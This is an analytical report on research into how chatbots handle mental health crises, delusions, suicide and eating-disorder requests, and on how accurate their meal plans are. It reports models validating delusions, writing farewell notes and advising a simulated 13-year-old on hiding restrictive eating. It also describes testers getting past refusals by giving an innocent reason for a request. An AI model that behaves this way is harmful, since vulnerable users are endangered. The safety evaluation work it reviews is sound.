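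Sentio, a family therapy training programme in California, graded whole replies from six models against a checklist in *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* Raters checked whether each reply acknowledged the risk, expressed concern, encouraged the user to seek help, named a specific resource and invited them to keep talking. Claude scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, but Sentio concluded that no model met basic clinical standards for high-risk situations. Such a checklist is easy to apply consistently, but a formulaic reply can get full marks. For example, the generic crisis messages that made the Reddit user feel worse when an AI character switched to them might have scored well.

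Two studies tested chatbots with conversations from invented teenagers. In October 2025, Brewster and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open that general-purpose chatbots failed to refer the user to a helpline or similar resource in about 25% of conversations, and that companion apps did worse on all five of the study's measures (Science News, *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*). Brewster cautioned that the study had not compared the chatbots with clinicians. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* describes an investigation by Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory, which found that chatbots responded well to explicit statements of crisis but consistently missed subtler clues.

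Late in 2025, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients in conversations with the free version of ChatGPT-5, in a test by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK. According to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), which relies on a report in The Guardian, ChatGPT went along with one "patient" who said he was the next Einstein and had made a discovery called "Digitospirit", and it offered to model related crypto investments. It congratulated another, who said he was invincible, on his "god-mode energy". When a third talked of "purifying" himself and his wife in a way that would have endangered them both, ChatGPT did not object at first and suggested the emergency services only after he had gone further.

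These replies are bad, and experienced clinicians judged them. But eWeek doesn't say how many conversations there were or how many replies were good, so the test shows only that such failures were possible. It is also unclear whether the clinicians used the version from before or after OpenAI's October update.

### OpenAI's scores of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, about five weeks before the King's College test was reported, OpenAI published far better results for its updated GPT-5. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company had defined how ChatGPT should behave in three kinds of sensitive conversation. Software then graded the model's replies in over 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. "Compliance" in the table is the share of replies that met the company's requirements.

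| Conversations about | Compliance, August GPT-5 | Compliance, October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on this test | Estimated fall in failures in real use | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

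(The "fall in failures on this test" is calculated from the two columns before it.)

The jump from 27% to 92% is large partly because the August version started low. On suicide, which OpenAI had been working on for longer, the August version already scored 77%.

GPT-5 seems to have improved more on the test than in real conversations in two of the three areas. For example, between the same two versions, failures in psychosis and mania fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in real conversations. The reductions for suicide and self-harm were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in real conversations.

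The clinicians' judgements show the smallest improvements, and they are the only results in the table that came from people. These results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and not with the August GPT-5. They also don't include a baseline rate, so a 39% reduction in the replies about psychosis that clinicians objected to could mean a fall from 50 in every 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

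### Why these scores are not failure rates

The test consisted of hard cases, because a test that the model always passes can't show whether the next version is better. The 8% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 8% of the people with psychosis who used it that autumn.

Suppose that 1,000 people in distress each have one conversation with a chatbot. In 950 of the conversations the person says plainly what is wrong, and the chatbot replies badly 1% of the time. The other 50 are as tricky as the ones in the test, and the chatbot replies badly in 20% of those. About 20 of the 1,000 conversations go badly, or 2%, while a test made up only of tricky conversations would report 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

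The 2% figure is per conversation, so it could also lead readers to underestimate a regular user's chance of getting a bad reply. If every conversation carried an independent 2% risk, someone who confided in the chatbot weekly for a year would have a 65% chance of at least one bad reply, though most bad replies would probably do no harm.

A reply can also fail the test for a minor fault. It has to meet several conditions at once, so a kind and sensible reply that omits a required suggestion may count against the model in the same way as one that agrees with a delusion. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings, so a different panel might have judged many of the same replies differently. The 92% measures how well GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules, not how many of its replies a given psychiatrist would approve of.

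### Tests of newer models

Independent researchers have also found improvement, though not at every company. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 kinds of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine models three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another language model graded the replies.

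Of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and Grok 4 worst. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 3, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Users with psychosis or mania received the most worrying replies, while users with OCD and those who mainly wanted reassurance received the least worrying. This does not necessarily contradict the clinicians' argument that reassurance feeds OCD, because the ranking uses a general score for concerning behaviour, and ten exchanges are too few to show what happens when someone asks the same question every evening for a month.

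Nature Medicine later published the study as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). One psychiatrist from the research team checked the automated grading for the preprint, and the journal version adds a validation study with a group of clinicians. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) summarises the study as finding that chatbots "frequently" amplify people's vulnerabilities. The study doesn't show that this happens frequently in ordinary use, because the simulated users were deliberately probing for bad replies.

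*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) isolated the effect of a delusion by running conversations in pairs. It used 40 real case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 fictional people. In one version, the person becomes steadily more distressed and, in the last four of 16 turns, mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or harming others. In the other version, the distress is the same, but the person also believes, for example, that they have received a spiritual revelation or that the chatbot is conscious.

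The six models produced 4,200 conversations, which another model graded. The table shows how often the models validated a delusion when they had only basic instructions.

| Model | Share of replies that validated the delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), OLMo 3 (7B), Qwen3 (30B) | 53–61% |

The models recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person to help in the version with the delusion. The failures were associated with accepting the user's premises, not with sympathy for their feelings, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that endorsement caused the harm and a friendly tone did not. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem. Telling it to look for delusional beliefs and then decide how to respond solved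 it only partly.

The study is reassuring for users of ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone can download all four weak models and build them into a product, so the results matter more for people who use a cheap app without knowing which model it runs on.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran the broadest test so far. On 31 August 2026 it published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The 157 invented users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce used automated judges to look for 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts, though only half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis.

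The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A rate of 36% is still high for people who may be acutely ill, and few users will know how often their own chatbot does this.

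Transluce's results are probably the best available guide to the models people were using in the second half of 2026, but they stop at July and so probably leave out GPT-6 Astra. The improvement also varies by product. In a delusion test described by 404 Media, the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest, and Grok and Gemini the least safe.

### Safety summaries

A chatbot that considers only the current conversation can miss a danger that was obvious in an earlier one. For example, a man might tell ChatGPT on Monday that his family would be better off without him, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask for help with a letter giving his dog to a neighbour. Without some record of Monday's chat, the request looks ordinary.

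OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's solution, which it calls safety summaries:

1. A model trained for safety work writes a short factual note when a conversation contains signs of serious risk.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT receives the note and can take it into account, for example by withholding details or suggesting support.

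In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe replies to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. They improved by 50% in long single conversations, where OpenAI had also trained the model to connect earlier warning signs with later requests. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been the reliability of over 95% that OpenAI reported for long conversations the previous October, because a 50% rise from there would exceed 100%. The new cases must have been harder, or OpenAI must have measured something else.

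The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is slightly worrying, because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist writing about suicide as suicidal. OpenAI says ordinary conversations did not get noticeably worse. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help with a delusion that builds up over many separate chats unless it led to one of those. They also create another record of a user's worst moments in order to give ChatGPT the continuity that a therapist provides.

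### Hints and practical requests

Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers in role plays about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The company Mpathic tested the models in May 2026 using 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by a team of 50 licensed clinicians.

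Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when the user asks for help with a task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the same reply increasingly both helps and harms. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This is progress, since older models were more likely to supply the note without the advice, but a test that checks only for a hotline number will pass some bad replies.

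Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shown her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing for the friend. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

The right response to a request for a story about suicide isn't obvious. Novelists write about suicide, and so do people who have lost someone to it. A chatbot that refused all such requests would be useless to these writers and might hurt people who find that writing helps. Asking users how they are before starting the story seems a reasonable compromise, though they can lie to get it.

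### Long conversations

In some tests, safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, as earlier research had given good reason to expect. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. But in the delusion test that 404 Media described, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on.

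A well-trained model may respond better in a longer conversation because it has more evidence that something is wrong, while a weaker one may increasingly go along with the user's story. If so, developers can fix chatbots that go wrong in long conversations, but no company has shown that its fix works over the months some people spend talking to a chatbot.

### Referral

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) probably describes the same research, a test called DistressBench by the company Scale AI. The test covered 25 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In about 35% of conversations, the model recognised the crisis but did not direct the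 user to a resource such as a hotline. Voss's headline wrongly presents this figure as a share of chatbots. Patrick Oathout, who leads safety at Scale AI, said the models tended to respond kindly instead of saying it was time to get help. Referrals also became less likely as conversations grew longer.

The 35% is higher than the 25% that Brewster and colleagues found a year earlier, but the two tests used different invented users and different models, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots have got worse. Transluce, which compared old and new models with the same users, found that newer ones connect people with human support more often. The 35% is also an average, and some models may do much better. On the test's overall measure of crisis support, Scale Labs lists Muse Spark 1.2 first with 88.39, ahead of its successor, version 1.3, with 84.88. Both models come from Meta, which owns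 a large stake in Scale AI.

Voss also mentions a September 2026 study by the testing company Vals AI, in which popular chatbots made safety errors in nearly 30% of simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health. Some of the chatbots agreed with users who rejected crisis support.

How much a missing referral matters depends on whether referrals work. Kelly Zuromski, a researcher at the nonprofit Crisis Text Line, has said it is unclear who follows through on them. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found no link between referrals and contacting a professional. Still, a hotline number is easy to include, and even a small effect would be worthwhile across so many users.

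In 2026 OpenAI also added a ChatGPT feature that can contact a trusted person if a user seems to be at risk of suicide. But Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. The feature is most useful to people who switch it on while they are well.

### What scripted tests miss

Simulated conversations are short. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, while a person who becomes deeply involved with a chatbot may exchange thousands over several months. Researchers at Stanford built a delusion test from the transcripts of 18 real users, which made it more realistic, but it did not include the memory features of a commercial chatbot. They found that some delusion-related behaviours were less common in newer models, and warned that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically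 safe.

Many researchers test a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, rather than through the public app, and the two can behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that API tests were not enough to judge a chatbot's effects in the real world. In the app, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but it still behaved badly at substantial rates. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. It could test older models only through the API, so part of the improvement it measured from older to newer models might not match what users of the old apps experienced.

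Results can also go out of date without any announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

Aquilina and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed well with human raters on whether a chatbot's reply confirmed a delusion or directed the user to help. It agreed with them much less on empathy, but the human raters also disagreed with one another about it. Bentley notes in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that the field has lacked a validated automated test of safety, and compares one automated test with human judgement.

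Most of these tests check whether a chatbot misses signs of danger, and they rarely check whether it treats ordinary distress as an emergency. A chatbot that offered a hotline number to everyone who complained about work would do well on many of them, but users would soon learn to ignore the number or stop mentioning their feelings. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most tests concentrate on emergencies and leave out everyday conversations about stress and relationships. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI has an interest in tests that reward helpfulness. The company developed its own broader test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

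Real transcripts can show a little more than scripted tests, which cannot show what a person does after reading the reply. In a collection of transcripts, Stanford researchers found 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbots answered them inconsistently.

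## How safe chatbots' dietary advice is

In August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide, which he took in place of table salt after consulting ChatGPT (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*). He had no history of psychiatric illness and went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. Staff held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range.

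As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He decided to experiment by removing the chloride instead, and for three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide that he had bought online. Sodium bromide still contains sodium, which is the part of salt that most health advice is about. He also remembered being tired, sleepless, thirsty and slightly unsteady, which fitted bromide poisoning. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was still stable without medication.

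His doctors never saw the conversation, so what ChatGPT told him is uncertain. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported as fact that the chatbot had suggested the swap to him, which the doctors could not confirm.

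The man was also an unusual patient who distilled his own water, kept to an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and had several vitamin deficiencies. He might have got the same idea from a chemistry textbook, but a dietitian would have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which say that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

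One case can't show how often this happens, and OpenAI has long since replaced both models. The poisoning caused the man's psychosis, so the case is not evidence that conversations with chatbots cause delusions.

### Meal plans with too little food

Asking a chatbot for a meal plan is more ordinary than replacing salt with bromide. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) tested five chatbots with four invented 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. The study used the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Perplexity. Each message gave the teenager's age, height and weight and asked, in Turkish, for a three-day weight-loss plan. The study's "60 plans" are daily menus, three for each teenager from each chatbot.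 For comparison, a dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day menu for each teenager.

The chatbots' menus averaged 695 fewer kilocalories (kcal) a day than the dietitian's, or roughly 30% less. Readers can check this figure against the missing grams the study reports for each nutrient, because carbohydrate and protein provide about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9.

| Nutrient | Average daily shortfall | Energy per gram | Missing energy |
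|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 114.62 g | 4 kcal | 458 kcal |
| Protein | 19.95 g | 4 kcal | 80 kcal |
| Fat | 15.84 g | 9 kcal | 143 kcal |
| Total | | | 681 kcal |

The total is within 15 kcal of the reported gap, so the figures are consistent, and about two-thirds of the missing energy was carbohydrate. The chatbots' menus must have contained less protein than the dietitian's, although protein made up a larger share of their energy. Bilen and colleagues contradict this in their discussion, where they say the chatbots' menus had 19.9 g more protein, but that would make the total only 521 kcal.

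But perhaps a third of the gap comes from the chatbots doing what they were asked. The researchers asked for weight loss, but the dietitian cut energy only for the two obese teenagers, by about 500 kcal a day. For the two overweight ones, who were still growing, the guidelines aim to keep weight steady or slow its rise. If the dietitian had made the same cut for them, the average gap would have been about 445 kcal. Following the request is only a partial defence, because a dietitian's job includes telling a 15-year-old that they don't need to lose weight.

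The comparison also depends on one dietitian's judgement, and another might have written rather different menus. All four reference menus got 36–37% of their energy from fat, slightly above the 35% maximum in the guidelines the study used, while the chatbots' averages were 41.5–44.5%. The statistical analysis treats the 60 menus as independent, although three days of menus from the same chatbot for the same teenager will resemble one another. This makes the average look more precise than it is, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

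### When the user states a calorie target

A second study, Dobrowolski's *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (2026), avoids the problem of weight loss by asking for menus for a healthy adult of normal weight aged 19 to 30, at 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 kcal a day. In May 2026, ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot (GPT-5) each wrote 35 days of menus for each target, 315 days in all. The table shows how far the typical day fell short.

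| Target | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kcal | 289 kcal | 460 kcal | 301 kcal |
| 2,500 kcal | 348 kcal | 535 kcal | 284 kcal |
| 3,000 kcal | 478 kcal | 371 kcal | 546 kcal |

These shortfalls are between 11% and 23% of the calorie target. Gemini's 3,000 kcal menus did best, but only 37% of their days came within 10% of the target. The request specified the target, so these results don't depend on a comparison with a dietitian's menu. The models were newer than most of those in the study of teenagers, so the problem had not disappeared by spring 2026.

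A likely reason is that a language model writes a menu as text. Menus of this kind often say "2,000 kcal" at the top, so the model can write that too without adding up the portions underneath. Bilen and colleagues cite one earlier study in which stating a target made the menus much more accurate and another in which ChatGPT still got the sums wrong.

The two studies found opposite faults in the menus. The teenagers' weight-loss menus had too little carbohydrate and a high proportion of fat, while Dobrowolski's had enough carbohydrate and too little fat by Polish standards. Bilen and colleagues suggest that the models were reproducing low-carbohydrate diets popular online, which would explain why the fault did not appear when the request was for a balanced diet. Dobrowolski attributes the low fat to some menus leaving out cooking fat. A tablespoon of oil contains about 120 kcal, so two or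 three missing tablespoons would account for much of the gap.

If this is right, people who follow the menus may eat more than the study suggests, because they will probably fry onions in oil even if the menu doesn't mention it. Dobrowolski points out that they may also eat less, since people leave food on their plates. The request was also for cheap and environmentally friendly meals, which may have kept the portions small.

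ChatGPT's and Copilot's menus generally had enough vitamins and minerals, but Gemini's often did not, especially at 2,000 kcal. No menu provided enough vitamin D, but this matters less because Polish guidelines recommend a supplement anyway. No menu contained a dangerous excess of any vitamin or mineral that has a safety limit.

Neither study measured what anyone ate. A healthy adult whose dinner is too small will usually get hungry and eat something else, so for most people these menus are probably a nuisance rather than a danger. Hunger is a less reliable safeguard for people who are ill, frail or determined to ignore it.

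### Simple questions and complicated patients

Other studies have had more favorable results. Bilen and colleagues cite a systematic review of ChatGPT's dietary advice in which most studies found satisfactory accuracy, and some found results as good as a dietitian's or better. In another study they cite, ChatGPT correctly answered about 84% of the questions on a nutrition test, although dietitians thought its answers were limited in clarity and practical use.

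Short menus have also been closer to the energy target than long ones. Dobrowolski mentions a 2025 study in which ChatGPT's one-day menus were close to the target. In another study, which used 10-day plans, 70% of ChatGPT's menus and 50% of Copilot's were within 10% of it. These studies were smaller, and their menus and methods differed, so length may not explain the difference.

The results are worse for people who are ill. Bilen and colleagues describe a comparison of several chatbots in which accuracy, completeness and consistency were particularly low for patients with more than one condition. In another study, ChatGPT's menus for people with chronic diseases sometimes included foods that could be unsuitable for them. Beans, nuts and bananas are good for most people, but they are rich in potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels in someone with advanced kidney disease. A chatbot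 that combines standard advice for diabetes with standard advice for high blood pressure could give such a person a menu that looks healthy but contains too much potassium.

The evidence supports using a chatbot to find out which foods contain iron or to get ideas for dinner, but not to manage a disease through diet without a professional checking the plan. One argument for using chatbots anyway is that many people can't see a dietitian, and Bilen and colleagues acknowledge that adolescents in many countries have trouble getting regular appointments. For people without access, the alternative might be a website or a friend's diet, and neither meal-plan study compared the chatbots with those.

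### Why ordinary weight-loss advice can harm someone with an eating disorder

Ordinary weight-loss advice is meant for people who weigh too much and will stop dieting when they reach a healthy weight. People with anorexia keep trying to lose weight even when they are underweight, so advice that would be sensible for most adults can make their illness worse, even if it is accurate.

An underweight 16-year-old might ask ChatGPT for a healthy way to lose a little weight before the summer, without mentioning what she weighs. ChatGPT can't see how thin she is, and her message looks like thousands of others from people whom the advice wouldn't harm, so she might get a moderate, friendly answer. She could take it as confirmation from a neutral source that she ought to be thinner, follow the advice, and come back for more.

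Encouragement can also do harm. Burger and Ghosh (2025), in *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that frequent exercise is usually considered healthy, but in anorexia it is often a compulsion or a response to the fear of gaining weight. A chatbot that congratulates a user with anorexia on exercising every day may therefore be praising a symptom. Burger and Ghosh also warn that feedback based only on calories can reinforce disordered eating, even if it seems objective.

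People with bulimia binge and then try to make up for it, and going without food makes the next binge more likely. A strict diet can therefore bring on the binges that the person hoped it would stop, and they may blame themselves rather than the diet.

These users are also less likely to tell the chatbot relevant facts about their health. A man with kidney disease may forget to mention it, but he has no reason to hide it. Vuraloğlu, Malas and Malas (2026) note in *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* that shame and secrecy often accompany bulimia and delay people from seeking help. Someone hiding an eating disorder from their family may choose a chatbot because it won't detect the disorder.

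Such users may be common enough to matter. In a survey of 315 Bulgarian high school students cited by Bilen and colleagues, about a quarter wanted to be thinner and about one in ten reported controlling their weight in unhealthy ways. The share is probably higher among teenagers who ask for weight-loss plans.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended Tessa, its chatbot for people with eating disorders, after complaints that it had given weight-loss advice. Burger and Ghosh cite the suspension of an eating-disorder chatbot that year as a sign that flaws can remain even after randomised trials. They argue that any AI output that could change how a patient eats or exercises is an intervention, and that developers should validate it as one. Purpose-built chatbots can still help, and Vuraloğlu and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which one reduced eating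 disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety. But ChatGPT's users include both people with eating disorders and people who simply want to lose weight, and the two groups need different advice.

### When the user names the illness

Chatbots seem to do fairly well when the user says what is wrong. In July 2025, Vuraloğlu and colleagues sent GPT-4o 32 messages in Turkish, adapted from a questionnaire about bulimia. In the example they publish, the user says she has bulimia and no regular mealtimes. The reply explains why regular meals help, suggests some, tells her not to judge herself for a binge and recommends professional treatment.

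A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist rated the replies out of 5, giving averages of 5.00 for information, 4.31 for feedback that helps people evaluate themselves, 4.28 for emotional support and 1.97 for practical help. The low score for practical help is not very informative, because that category includes things like money and access to services, which a chatbot can hardly provide. The perfect score for information is also a little suspicious, because if every reply got full marks, the scale could not distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

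There is less research on anorexia. Witkowska and Bzikowska-Jura (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anorexia Nervosa Care*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 a detailed description of one patient and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They also had each chatbot play a patient with anorexia in a 25-question interview. They judged the analyses orderly and appropriate but found the chatbots limited in empathy. They used no scoring system or independent raters, and playing a patient is very different from advising one.

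The patient they describe shows how little it can take to set off the illness. She began to change how she ate after a relative said admiringly that she could eat a lot and still look good, and a poor cholesterol result strengthened her resolve. The chatbots had her full history, including her weight loss and exercise, but in an ordinary chat she might have asked only how to lower her cholesterol.

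These studies suggest that the models can produce suitable information about eating disorders when the prompt makes the illness clear. The studies provide little evidence about how the models respond to people who hide it.

### Ten invented adolescents

Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, came closer to testing a user who does not name the illness. They wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, some were upset by a comment or by how they looked, and two had a possible eating disorder. Those two said health professionals had called them underweight, that they did not trust their parents or doctors, and that they wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret.

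The researchers ran each script once on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and once on Claude Instant between December 2023 and January 2024. In all 20 conversations, the chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and encouraged the child to talk to a trusted adult or a professional. When the children with a possible eating disorder rejected that idea, the chatbots suggested ways of talking to their parents and listening to their concerns.

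But the chatbots also mixed support with advice on eating less, and sometimes listed commercial diets even when a child had given their age. They did not ask for more information and never pointed to a specific regulated service such as the NHS. A child with the same worry could get a protective or a risky answer depending on how they worded the question. Children who asked about their appearance were told that bodies naturally differ, while those who asked about weight or dieting tended to get advice on managing their weight.

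Adults wrote the scripts, though they checked that the language was simple enough and consulted people who had had eating disorders. Real teenagers might say less, use slang or argue more. Both models are also about three years old, so the study is more useful for identifying the kinds of mistake to look for than for judging current chatbots.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

The best-known test is *Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds and talked to GPT-4o. One, "Sophie", was unhappy with her appearance and fixated on losing weight. Another was interested in self-harm and suicide, and the third in alcohol and drugs. Within 20 minutes of registering as Sophie, the researchers had obtained a dangerously restrictive diet plan, and within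 25 minutes they had advice on hiding her eating habits from her family. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could often get an answer by giving an innocent reason for asking.

They then sent each of their 60 prepared prompts to the model 20 times through the API and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. Nearly half of the harmful replies also suggested ways to continue the conversation. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the chats and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then provided a detailed plan, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

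The 53% covers all three topics, so the figure for eating disorders alone could be quite different. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Many of the prompts openly asked for something dangerous, so the figure doesn't show how often teenagers' questions get a harmful answer. Still, a 13-year-old with an eating disorder might well ask for something dangerous, and a product that children use should be able to handle such questions.

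Testing through the API may have made ChatGPT look safer than it was. ChatGPT gave at least one harmful reply to 36 of the 60 prompts through the API, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times, compared with 45 in the app. But in the app the researchers could also persuade ChatGPT to answer after it refused, so the difference can't be attributed to the product alone.

Newer models did not clearly do better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) found harmful content in chatbots' replies to 23% of prompts, but it tested different products, so the rise to 53% doesn't show a decline in safety. In a fairer comparison from October 2025, the group sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to a news report reposted by Patient Safety Learning. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52. This difference could be due to chance. The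 group also tested how OpenAI handles complaints, using a new account for a 13-year-old and conversations that included one about eating disorders. It reported the result in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* (2025).

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) give separate figures for eating disorders. They sent ten of the group's prompts on the subject to three later models, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. It judged 18% of GPT-5's replies harmful, 58% of GPT-5.1's and 54% of GPT-5.2's. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose chatbot, Ash, scored 8.4%, so they had an interest in the result.

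The decline after GPT-5 is less dramatic than it looks because the test used only ten prompts. A model that goes from always refusing four of them to always answering them will score 40 percentage points worse. The GPT-5.2 result also seems to contain a mistake, because the significance test reported for it fits a harmful share of about 72%, not 54%.

The same researchers ran another set of prompts, covering suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, in which every request was plainly unsafe. All three GPT models answered safely 100% of the time, though they had done much worse on the other set. The models had probably learned to refuse the most obvious requests but not the more ambiguous ones, which also caused most of the remaining trouble in the tests on suicide. The researchers' two tests also used different definitions of harm, so part of the contrast may come from the grading.

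None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra, and Transluce's large test of newer models did not include users with eating disorders. The improvement Transluce found in replies about suicide and delusions may not extend to dietary advice, because dangerous requests about food are much harder to tell from ordinary ones.

### Whether chatbots should refuse

Obese teenagers have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, and some of them need help with their diet. They might not get it if companies made their chatbots refuse to discuss weight loss with teenagers. Sheen and colleagues also warn that a teenager who gets a refusal may go to an eating disorder forum instead, where the advice could be much worse.

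They suggest that a chatbot should ask for more information and adjust its answer accordingly. If a child says they want to lose weight secretly, for example, it would stop giving diet and exercise advice and direct them to support. This seems a better approach, but it depends on what the user is willing to reveal, and a child who learns that mentioning secrecy ends the advice may stop mentioning it.

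Companies could reduce this problem by having their chatbots give everyone safer advice. A reply to a teenager could leave out calorie targets, recommend regular meals and suggest seeing a doctor before trying to lose weight, even without any sign of illness. Most teenagers would lose little by this, and those hiding an eating disorder would have less to misuse. But the tests described here cover only the replies. There is little evidence of how people eat after getting a chatbot's advice, apart from individual reports such as a few eating-disorder cases in Danish psychiatric records. A trial could assign adults without eating disorders to different styles of advice and record what they ate over several weeks. Studying the people at greatest risk would be much harder, because researchers could not ethically give them advice expected to do harm.

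## Whether chatbot companionship relieves loneliness or creates dependence

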